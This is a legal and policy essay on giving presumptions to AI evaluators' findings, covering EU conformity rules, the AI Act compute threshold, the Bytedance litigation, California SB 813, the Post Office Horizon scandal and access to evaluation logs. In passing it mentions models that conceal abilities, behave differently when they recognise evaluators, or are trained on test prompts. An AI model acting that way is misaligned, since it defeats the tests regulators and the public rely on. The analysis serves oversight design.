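These errors might suggest that no AI finding deserves a presumption yet. Before February 2025, AISI wrote in its early-lessons article that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the science of evaluation as not fully mature, and says that established methods cannot provide high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. If the experts won't vouch for their conclusions, it is hard to see why a court should presume them correct. A presumption could also slow progress, because an evaluator with legal protection for its published protocol has less reason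 to replace it.

This is a convincing argument against presuming that a model is safe, and a good one against presuming that broad claims about danger are correct. It is much weaker for recorded results, because an evaluator doesn't need a mature science of evaluation to establish that a model completed The Last Ones in three logged runs. Without a presumption, the tribunal would still have to decide the case with the same immature science, and the developer's own tests have the same weaknesses.

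A legislature that wants to go beyond recorded results could vary the strength of the presumption with the depth of the testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest level, the evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and receives minimal information about the model. The middle level gives partial access to the model's workings and substantial information, and the highest gives full access and comprehensive information. The time allowed for the evaluation also matters.

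Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for private audits of whole companies:

| Level | Typical audit | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, mostly through the model's ordinary interface | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
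| 2, moderate | Months, with partial internal access and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to all models | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous verification designed to catch active deception | Completely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

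In January 2026, they thought the first level was achievable, expected the second to be achievable by mid-year, and thought the top two were not yet feasible.

The levels need some adapting because a government test of one model is narrower than an audit of a company. A statute might presume recorded results correct at every level. It could also presume correct a finding that the model has a particular ability, once the evaluator has reached something like the second level and checked that the result holds when the task changes. Even then, this presumption should shift only the burden of production. A presumption that a model lacks an ability should require something like the third level.

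An evaluator with deep access to a model must still show the six facts. Deep access mostly fixes weak elicitation and does little to fix a flawed test. OpenAI had complete access to its own models and still reported scores from a flawed set of problems for many months.

Grading also gives developers that expect an adverse finding a reason to refuse deeper access, since refusing keeps the finding at a level with little legal weight. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, and that there be a fair process for resolving disagreements. A statute could let the tribunal treat the finding as if the evaluator had the access it reasonably requested.

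They also warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each one to lapse automatically when its key assumptions stop being true. The D.C. Circuit dealt with a similar problem in *Chrysler Corp. v. EPA* (1980). It upheld a recall of 1975 cars that the Environmental Protection Agency had certified before sale, because later tests showed that many of them exceeded the emission limits on the road. An AI finding should lose its presumption when the model, its safeguards or the available tools change materially. But a developer shouldn't escape an adverse finding by making a trivial update and changing the version number. The statute will have to define a material change, and evaluators have not yet agreed on how large a change in capability should count.

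## Presumptions for and against the developer: conformity and systemic risk

The AI Act takes the presumption of conformity from EU product law, where it has long helped manufacturers that follow a recognised standard. The Act also contains a presumption against developers, which treats a model trained with enough computing power as highly capable before anyone has tested it.

### How a product earns the EU presumption

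A lift for raising cars in a garage would go through five steps:

1. EU law sets a requirement in general terms, for instance that a machine must not endanger the people who use it.
2. The Commission asks one of the three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to turn the requirement into technical detail, such as the load a lift must bear.
3. The Commission checks the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Until then, the standard creates no presumption.
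4. The manufacturer builds and tests the lift to the standard, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. For some products, an independent body must check the work.
5. Authorities throughout the EU must presume that the lift meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that uses another design has to show by other means that the design meets the requirement. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so meeting a standard on mechanical strength does not create a presumption that the wiring is safe.

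Two procedures can displace the presumption. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a standard does not meet the legal requirement, it can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the standard's published reference. Every manufacturer that relied on the standard loses the presumption to the same extent, including those whose products have never caused problems.

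The safeguard procedure deals with individual products. A national authority that finds a certified product dangerous can order the manufacturer to fix or withdraw it, but must give its reasons to the Commission and the other member states. Under the AI Act's version, they normally have three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. Article 82 also lets an authority act against an AI system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

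Officials may not skip these procedures. In Medipac (C-6/05, 2007), a public hospital in Crete invited bids for surgical thread and rejected Medipac's, which carried the CE marking, after its surgeons reported technical problems. The Court of Justice held that the hospital could not itself reject CE-marked thread on safety grounds. It had to suspend the purchase and report the surgeons' concerns to the national authority responsible for the safeguard procedure, and it would be bound by the outcome. If the delay threatened its work, the hospital could take proportionate interim steps to get the supplies it needed.

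In AGM-COS.MET (C-470/03, 2007), an Italian company sued the Finnish state and Tarmo Lehtinen, who worked on product safety at a Finnish ministry. Lehtinen had said on television that the company's vehicle lifts breached the standard and were dangerous, although the lifts were certified and the ministry had not used the safeguard procedure against them. The Court held that his statements counted as the state's if viewers could reasonably suppose that he spoke with the authority of his office. That depended partly on whether he had made clear that the views were his own and whether the ministry had promptly corrected him. If the statements did count as the state's, they unlawfully obstructed trade in certified goods, and the state could have to pay damages.

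This could make an AI evaluator nervous about warning the public. An evaluator that reports a recorded result, with its limits, is probably in a safer legal position than Lehtinen, whose mistake was to announce a breach that no competent authority had found. A statute that gives developers a presumption of conformity should expressly let evaluators publish test results, but allow a conclusion that a model breaks the law only through the formal procedure.

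### The code of practice gives less

Article 40 of the AI Act creates the presumption of conformity for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) repeat it for the duties of model providers. For the most powerful models, these duties include testing and reducing systemic risk. In both cases the presumption requires a harmonised standard.

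Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on the code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission found adequate in August 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A written before the code was final, explains that following an approved code is a way to demonstrate compliance but does not provide a presumption of conformity. The AI Office may still consider a provider's adherence when monitoring compliance, and the Commission may do so when setting a fine.

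Suppose a developer tests its model for hacking ability with a small token budget and finds nothing alarming. If a harmonised standard permitted that budget, the Commission would have to presume that the test was adequate unless it had evidence to rebut the presumption or grounds to restrict the standard. If the developer had only followed the code, the Commission could weigh the code's wording with everything else and conclude that the test was too weak.

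The standards that would provide the presumption are late. The European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk systems, and a draft on quality management reached public consultation only in October 2025. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appeared to be in force by late 2026. Developers can fairly complain that they cannot yet obtain the certainty the law provides for. But for now, a code without a presumption suits the state of the science better. A standard written today would have to specify harnesses and pass marks that evaluators still dispute, and models that passed an outdated test would keep the presumption until someone completed a formal objection.

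### American proposals to reward a passed assessment

California considered giving developers much more. The 2025 version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the official summary of each version, a developer sued for injury or property damage would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if the model was certified when the injury happened.

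The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for scrutiny, but it would have disadvantaged injured claimants, who would have had to overcome a certificate from an organisation they had not chosen and whose tests they might never see. A rewrite in January 2026 removed the presumption.

Governor Newsom signed a much smaller law on 9 September 2026, after the Senate approved the final text 39–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up, by the start of 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations", but does not require anyone to hire one. It also states that the chapter is not a state endorsement of any AI model.

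Neither a presumption nor a defence remained in the new law. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed under a standard the law identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This probably stops a judge from excluding evidence of the audit as irrelevant, but it does not shift any burden to the claimant. The sentence also refers to the audit being performed, not to its result, so a claimant could use an audit whose findings the developer ignored.

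The law leaves some doubt about which standards count. An earlier version would have had a state commission write standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that it was unclear whether these would be advice or regulatory benchmarks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law drops the commission and tells the agency only to "identify and consider" existing standards when it decides which auditors qualify. A developer that wants to use its audit in court may therefore first have to argue about whether the agency identified the standard.

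Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, rejects the 2025 idea. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposed framework for federal law from August 2026, would have government examiners test covered models and inspect developers' safety practices. No result from the government or a private verifier would create immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. Compliance would still have one legal benefit, which is that a developer that met a federal obligation would also satisfy a state rule covering the same conduct, provided the federal obligation was at least as protective.

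A developer would therefore avoid duplicate regulation without gaining protection against claims by people its model injures. This division is sensible because state and federal regulators can ask each other for the evidence behind a finding, while an injured person usually has no part in the examination and no way to question it. It gives developers less reason to undergo a voluntary audit. ARI avoids that problem by making government examination compulsory, but California has made its audits voluntary and removed the main reward for them.

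### The presumption against large models

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

A common approximation for an ordinary language model is:

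training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. If the developer extends training to 20 trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. The developer can calculate this number in advance, so this basic fact is much harder to dispute than a test result.

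The presumed fact is less secure because high-impact capability is relative to the best current models, which keep improving, while the 10²⁵ threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. A model just above the threshold was close to the leaders in 2023 but may be well behind them now. More efficient training causes the opposite error, because developers can then train powerful models with too little compute to trigger the presumption. ARI would set its own threshold ten times higher, add a test of at least $100 million in annual training costs, and later replace compute with a definition based on capabilities. The Commission may designate individual models below the EU threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

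A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold or it learns that the model will. The notification may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the provider fails to demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

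If a European company trained the 20-trillion-token model mainly to translate documents, its best argument would probably be that the model is much weaker than the leading ones. It could run them all on the same tests of hacking, biology and programming, with equal effort at elicitation, and show a large gap. Such a gap is easier to prove than the complete absence of a dangerous ability, because a flaw in the shared tests may affect all the models. The company's safeguards would be a weaker argument, since the duties it wants to avoid exist partly to make providers test and maintain safeguards.

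A provider may have to submit its notification and accompanying arguments before it has a finished model to test. The Commission notes in its published answers that providers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. A court could read Article 52 as allowing the provider to add evidence later, but the text does not explicitly allow this. A better rule would let the provider submit test results within a fixed period after training ends.

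A provider whose model the Commission has designated individually may ask for a reassessment after six months. The provider must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and if the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. On a literal reading, this right doesn't extend to models caught by the compute threshold. That seems backwards, because the amount of compute used to train a model never falls, so a provider caught by the threshold particularly needs a way to show that the frontier has advanced.

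### How strong must the rebuttal be?

No court has yet interpreted these words in the AI Act, but the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses similar ones. The DMA imposes special duties on large online platforms ("gatekeepers"). It presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it exceeds certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU and either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion.

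ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, exceeded the thresholds, and TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022. The company argued that its EU turnover was low, that most of its market value came from China, and that TikTok's users also used rival networks. The Commission rejected these arguments without a full investigation and designated ByteDance in September 2023.

The EU's General Court (2024) upheld the Commission's decision in *Bytedance v Commission* (T-1077/23). ByteDance had argued that raising doubts, or offering prima facie evidence, should be enough to make the Commission investigate. The court held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are called into question, though it need not disprove them conclusively. It also held that the Commission must consider any evidence that directly relates to the presumptions, including non-quantitative evidence,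 because accepting only evidence that repeated the thresholds would make the presumption irrebuttable in practice, contrary to the DMA.

The case also shows how a relevant argument can fail for lack of evidence. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a blog post on the appeal hearing, the Commission had been wrong to dismiss ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant. But ByteDance had not shown that obstacles prevented it from using its global wealth in Europe, so the presumption stood. An AI developer could make the same mistake by pointing out that its model specialises in translation without testing what else the model can do.

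ByteDance appealed, and on 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi would keep the high standard and require arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". In his view, the Commission must open an investigation before rejecting arguments that meet this standard, and the company must submit all its evidence with its notification. The opinion does not bind the judges, who follow such advice in about four cases out of five. In *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, The Straits Times expected a ruling "in the coming months".

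| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic fact | Company size and user numbers | More than 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Presumed fact | The company meets the conditions for a gatekeeper | The model has high-impact capabilities |
| First hurdle for the company | Substantiated arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumption | Substantiated arguments that demonstrate the absence of systemic risk |
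| Next stage if it succeeds | Usually a market investigation | None |
| Deadline for the Commission's decision | 45 working days | None in Article 52 |

An AI developer could argue that *Bytedance* sets too high a standard for the AI Act. The General Court relied on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", but Article 52 contains only "exceptionally". According to Schrepel, Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate. If the Court of Justice bases the standard on "manifestly" alone, the case will be a weaker precedent for AI.

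The Commission can reasonably answer that rebutting the presumption under the AI Act should be at least as hard as it was for ByteDance under the DMA. Under the DMA, a company only has to cast enough doubt on the presumption to obtain an investigation, where it gets another chance to rebut it. ByteDance did not obtain one, but Microsoft did for Bing and Edge, as did Apple for iMessage, and none of those three services was designated. The AI Act has no second stage, and the provider must demonstrate at once that its model does not present systemic risks.

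The Commission's reading fits the text better, but it makes the timing problem worse. If a provider must prove its whole case at once, possibly before it has finished training the model, the presumption comes close to the irrebuttable kind that the General Court would not accept under the DMA. An AI statute would do better to copy the DMA's two stages. The developer would first produce credible comparative results, which would oblige the evaluator to test the model, and the final decision would rest on those tests. The statute should also define the first-stage standard in ordinary evidentiary terms. Schrepel searched 1,061 EU competition judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the judgment under appeal.

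### Who may rely on a favourable finding, and against whom

The presumption of conformity mainly restrains public authorities. In James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt (C-613/14, 2016), a builder sued over stone filling that had cracked the floors and walls of a Dublin youth centre. EU law presumes that a building product is fit for use if it complies with the relevant standard, but the Court of Justice held that this presumption did not bind a court deciding whether a seller had supplied goods of proper quality under a private contract.

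American law sometimes gives an official approval more force. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), a heart catheter had burst inside a patient, and the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's premarket approval of the device barred his claims under state law. The Court had allowed similar claims in Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), over a pacemaker that the agency had cleared through a quicker process. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a device for premarket approval and 20 hours reviewing one for clearance. Both decisions interpreted a statute about conflicting state requirements, but they suggest a sensible principle for AI, that an evaluation should be more thorough when its findings would limit other people's rights more.

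A Texas law shows how a legislature could limit the developer's protection. If a federal agency approved a product before sale, the manufacturer is presumed not liable for the risks the agency considered. A claimant can rebut this presumption by showing that the agency's standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information that mattered to the approval and to the injury.

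An AI statute could let a developer rely on a favourable finding against the regulator that adopted it, so that the regulator could not restrict the same version of the model on the same evidence. The statute could also require other regulators to consider the finding and explain any disagreement. Customers could cite it as evidence that they chose a supplier carefully, and courts could admit it in injury cases without presuming it valid. The finding should apply only to the risks tested. If an evaluator found no serious hacking ability, for example, that should not count in the developer's favour when someone claims that the model helped make a poison.

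### What ends the presumption

A single good counterexample can refute a favourable finding that a model cannot do something. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model cannot complete The Last Ones, and a university team later records the same version completing it without help. The evaluator should check the team's logs and repeat the run. If the result holds, the presumption should end, even if the model had failed a hundred earlier attempts.

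A serious incident may justify suspending the presumption before anyone knows the cause. The presumption should end if the developer gave the evaluator false or incomplete information, even if no new test has shown danger. The DMA similarly allows the Commission to reopen a designation that rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

Model updates are harder to handle, because developers make them constantly and most are harmless. Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of letting an approval carry over too easily. American regulators certified it as a new version of an aircraft first approved in the 1960s, focusing on the parts that had changed. One change was software that could push the nose down. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the safety analysis submitted to regulators assumed the software could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but on the aircraft delivered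 to airlines it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees. Two crashes in which the software played a part killed 346 people.

The amount of retraining would be a poor test of whether a safety finding still holds for an AI model. In OpenAI's tests on ARC-AGI-3, two changes to a model's settings nearly tripled its score with no retraining. The test is appealing because it gives a number, and the Commission adopted a guideline of this kind in July 2025 for companies that modify someone else's model. They normally take on a model provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. That may work for allocating paperwork.

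A statute could instead ask whether a change might reasonably affect the ability or safeguard that the finding covers, and require the developer to report such changes before release. The answer would often differ for favourable and adverse findings:

| Change | Favourable finding | Adverse finding |
|---|---|---|
| New version number only | Continues | Continues |
| Further training in a relevant skill | Lapses until a retest | Continues |
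| New tools, longer memory or a larger token budget | Lapses for abilities that these could improve | Continues |
| Stronger safeguards on the same model | Continues | Continues for the underlying ability; the developer may seek a new finding on the released product |
| Publication of the model's weights | Lapses if it depended on safeguards that users can remove | Continues |

Under the adverse column, a developer that has tried to train a dangerous ability out of its model should have to show that a strong attempt at elicitation no longer finds it. This may seem harsh, but such training can hide an ability that a skilled user could recover. The evaluator could reduce the burden by retesting only the affected ability and by agreeing in advance on routine changes, such as translated menus, that developers need not report.

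### Challenges by outsiders

A developer will challenge an adverse finding if enough money is at stake, but it has no reason to challenge a mistaken finding in its favour. The people whom the mistake would harm may not know about it, and even if they do, courts often refuse to hear their case. In Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone challenged the agency's decisions to relax the conditions on its use. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they neither prescribed nor used the drug and had not shown that the decisions injured them. Security researchers who think an evaluator has wrongly cleared a model could face the same obstacle.

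Competitors may find it easier to challenge a finding that favors a developer. Wolters Kluwer notes that the rival browser company Opera went to the General Court after the Commission decided not to designate several Microsoft services under the DMA. A rival has the money and knowledge to find real errors, but it also gains from delaying a better product and has little reason to expose a weakness that its own models share.

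The developer also cannot always contest reasoning it dislikes in a favourable decision. In Coca-Cola v. Commission (T-125/97, 2000), the Commission had approved a merger but described Coca-Cola's British business as dominant. The EU court refused to hear the company's challenge because the description had no binding effect of its own. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court likewise declared Apple's legal actions over iMessage inadmissible in July 2026.

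A statute can let people challenge a favourable finding even if they lack standing in court. The AI Act's scientific panel can already alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk, and companies that build on a model can complain that its provider is breaking the rules. An AI evaluator could go further and accept a challenge from anyone who submits evidence it can check, such as a log from the released version or a specific fault in the scoring. It would have to reply within a fixed period, say 30 days, and give reasons if it refused to retest. Requiring checkable evidence would discourage rivals from filing empty complaints. The favourable finding could remain in force during the review unless the evidence pointed to serious danger.

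Outsiders also need to know that a finding exists. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model that escapes classification after a successful rebuttal does not appear on it. If a developer wants to use a favourable finding against a regulator or in court, the evaluator should first publish the version tested, the abilities covered, the protocol and the date.

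## Giving the developer the evidence behind the finding

A developer can have the right to rebut an adverse finding but be unable to do so, because the records that would reveal a mistake are usually in the evaluator's files. British courts convicted hundreds of people under a presumption they had the legal right to rebut but no practical means of rebutting.

### The Post Office convictions

In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfall, and when Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted them. Bugs in the software could cause it to report shortfalls that did not exist.

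Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's record to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission proposed repeal in 1997. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says the Post Office had argued for the change when the Commission consulted on it. From 2000, courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

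This presumption is mild on paper. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant only has to show that the software may have been faulty, and the burden then moves to whoever relies on the evidence. But a subpostmaster saw only her own branch's terminals. To raise a serious doubt, she needed the records of known errors and of faults at other branches, which the Post Office and Fujitsu did not volunteer. Lawyers for Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked several times for more disclosure about the system, according to infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*. A jury convicted her in 2010 without the full error records, and she went to prison while pregnant.

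Each conviction also made the next one easier to obtain. In Hamilton v Post Office (2021), the Court of Appeal observed that successful prosecutions had appeared to reinforce "the asserted reliability of Horizon". An AI evaluator could gain a reputation for reliability in the same way, because a finding that nobody was able to contest looks much like one that was contested and upheld.

Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, by the Law Gazette's count. Solicitors Journal's lower figure of over 700 probably covers only the Post Office's own prosecutions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999. Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute in May 2024.

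The error records came out mainly because 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. *Resolving disputes through computer evidence*, from Bentham's Gaze, reports that a large part of the lawsuit's cost went on forcing the Post Office to hand over documents about Horizon's bugs so that experts could explain them to the judge. The claimants settled in 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs.

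The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the convictions to the Post Office's "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" and warns that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. That's true, but the burden of proof affects how much a party discloses. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon worked, it would have had to explain the error records or risk losing.

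The ministry's review closed in April 2025 and had produced no new rule by the following spring. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to replace the presumption with a new rule: if computer evidence was open to reasonable challenge, courts should admit it only if they were satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment, trusting the minister to deal with the problem through court rules and guidance for prosecutors. Parallel Parliament also quotes another peer, Baroness Kidron, who asked how anyone could make their case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged".

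Court rules alone may not be enough. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for June record the committee's view that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The minutes contain no item on computer evidence, but if the same limit applies to it, the committee could require earlier disclosure without being able to abolish the presumption.

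The main lesson for someone drafting an AI statute is that weakening a presumption does little for a party with no evidence, because the regulator wins under every version if the developer brings nothing. A frontier developer is better placed than a subpostmaster because it can run its own model, but those tests show only how the model behaves and can't show what went wrong in the evaluator's test.

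### What the EU procedure provides

The most detailed procedure now in force is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August and governs how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose models and fines their providers.

Article 2 gives the evaluators broad access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. It can demand every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the decision requesting it must specify the technical means and a deadline. The provider therefore learns how the evaluators will connect to its model, but the article does not entitle it to know which tasks or harness they will use.

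Under Article 2(3), the Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This power is justified because a provider that could read the prompts could train the model on them, or make it behave differently whenever it recognised the evaluators' account. But the regulation does not require the Commission or its experts to keep their own log.

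Article 3 lets the provider object to an outside expert. When assessing the expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management and staff, as well as any contracts between the expert and an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It may dismiss an expert if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. This is a high standard, and the article doesn't expressly require the Commission to name the expert before testing begins. Article 4 allows direct appointments from the AI Act's scientific panel, so the text permits a panel member whose alert started an investigation to test the model, though a careful Commission would avoid this.

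If the Commission is considering a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. The March 2026 draft would have allowed as few as 14 days, as CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) noted. The page limit is manageable because annexes containing only evidence do not count towards it if they are of reasonable length. The deadline is harder to meet because the provider cannot see the file until it receives the preliminary findings. It must then request access, name its outside experts and let them read the logs before it can design a new test. The regulation does not pause the deadline during these steps, so a provider should request an extension under Article 13 at once.

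Article 8 divides the file into three parts:

- The provider itself receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with confidential passages removed.
- Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the accessible file without redactions. They may not work for the provider or pass the contents on to it.
- Nobody on the provider's side has a right to the Commission's internal documents, or to those of the scientific panel and other authorities.

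In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts if the harm to the party that submitted it would outweigh the provider's need to see it. It can also provide redacted documents instead to avoid disproportionate delay or work.

The biggest uncertainty, which the regulation should have settled expressly, is whether the evaluators' test logs are "internal documents". A provider should argue that they are evidence. The Commission's 2005 notice on access to competition files, which applies a similar exclusion, lets companies see the results, terms of reference and methodology of a study the Commission has commissioned. An expert's evaluation of a model is much like such a study. The argument is weaker if the AI Office's own staff ran the test, though the logs would serve the same purpose.

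These file rights also apply only when the Commission proposes a fine. An order to restrict or withdraw a model could cost the provider much more. Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, applies a provision of EU product law to such orders. It entitles a company to the exact grounds and normally to at least ten working days to respond, but includes no right of access to the file. The provider could still rely on the general right of access to one's file in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but without the detailed arrangements in Article 8. The Commission can order interim measures even before it opens fining proceedings. A statute would do better to require disclosure whenever the regulator makes an adverse finding, regardless of what action it then takes.

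### Could the provider reconstruct the test?

Suppose the Commission's expert reports that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten runs. The provider, which had to switch off its logging, receives only a report describing the network and the result. It builds a similar network and runs the model ten times, and the model completes the attack once.

The Commission learns very little from this. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent has about a 15 percent chance of succeeding no more than once in ten attempts. The expert can also say that the provider's harness was weaker, and the provider can't answer without knowing what the expert's harness contained. If somebody left an administrator's password on the original network, the provider has no reason to suspect it, because its own copy of the network never had one.

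Without any logs, then, a provider can contest the inference about its model's abilities by running better tests, but it can't realistically contest the raw result. It doesn't need its own logs if it can get the evaluator's. With the full transcripts, an expert could find where the model opened the password file. The provider could also feed a transcript back through the model and calculate how probable each recorded word was. If the transcript contained long passages that the model would almost never produce, it probably came from a different version of the model or had been altered. This check requires everything the model received, including hidden instructions and tool outputs, because missing context can make ordinary text look improbable.

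A sealed log would give the Commission most of the secrecy it needs. The provider's system could record the traffic in encrypted form, and an independent body could hold the only key, for use if the provider disputed the finding. If that seemed too risky, the evaluator could keep the log and give the provider a cryptographic hash of it at the end of each day. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Since Article 2(3) allows the Commission to disable logging only "to the extent necessary", a provider could argue that the Commission must consider these arrangements before it demands that all logging stop.

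A hash proves only that nobody has changed the log since the evaluator sealed it. The evaluator could still have left out a run, so the daily record should include a numbered list of every run started.

### What evaluators have to keep secret

Evaluators want to reuse their test items, and an item such as a simulated network that took months to build loses much of its value once developers train on it. This is a strong reason to withhold items still in use from the team that trains the model, but a weaker reason to withhold them from an outside expert. The reason no longer applies once the evaluator stops using the item.

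Dangerous questions about weapons are a different problem. A frontier developer probably employs people who write similar questions, and its model may have written the answer in dispute, so the main risk is that the material will leak from the company or end up in a public court file. The evaluator can reduce this risk by controlling who makes copies, while still letting some people on the developer's side see the material.

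Evidence is harder to share when the testing methods are classified. A security agency may have tested the model on a real software vulnerability that it wants left unpatched, or its choice of tasks may reveal what it knows about a foreign government's plans. Showing such evidence to one more person carries a real risk, but a judge will struggle to tell when the agency is exaggerating that risk.

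An evaluator may also hold other companies' secrets. If the legal test compares a model with its rivals, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does, the developer will want the rivals' scores and the settings that produced them. Competition authorities regularly deal with this problem, and Article 8's use of outside lawyers and experts resembles their solution.

### Testing the compromises

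| Compromise | Mistakes it could reveal | Mistakes it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the evidence | Wrong model version, runs left out of the total, weak reasoning | A leftover password or a faulty scoring script |
| Retired test items | Unclear instructions, scoring errors common to all items | A flaw in one live item |
| A cleared outside expert with the full logs | Almost any mistake in the test | Oddities that only the developer's engineers would recognise |
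| Inspection on the evaluator's premises | Almost any mistake that visitors can find in the time allowed | Mistakes that take long experiments to confirm |

A summary is easy to produce, but the evaluator writes it, and an evaluator that has overlooked a mistake will leave the mistake out of the summary too. Under Article 9, the Commission can require a company that redacts a document to describe each piece of information it has removed. An evaluator should have to do the same. A description such as "Two lines removed: file name and password" would give the developer something to ask about that blacked-out text alone would not.

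Retired items can be misleading if the evaluator chooses which ones to release, because it may pick the best ones. The tribunal or an outside expert should choose them at random from the items that counted towards the finding. The evaluator would have to replace the released items, so this approach works better for a set of 500 short questions than for a single elaborate network.

A cleared expert is usually the best option, but qualified people are scarce. Most people who have tested frontier models work for a developer, an evaluator or a contractor to one of them. The expert also needs to talk to the developer. British courts have used special advocates, lawyers who see secret evidence on someone's behalf but generally may not discuss the case with that person after seeing it. In A and Others v United Kingdom (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this system only where the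 person knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. Similarly, an expert who finds a strange command in a log may need to ask the developer's engineers whether their model normally produces it. The evaluator could let the expert send written questions after checking that they contain no secrets.

Inspection on the evaluator's premises suits evidence that is dangerous to copy, and Article 8 already permits disclosure there. The visitors need to start the test environment, rerun the scoring script and change one condition at a time; reading a printed log would not be enough. They should be able to take their notes away once the evaluator has removed any sensitive details.

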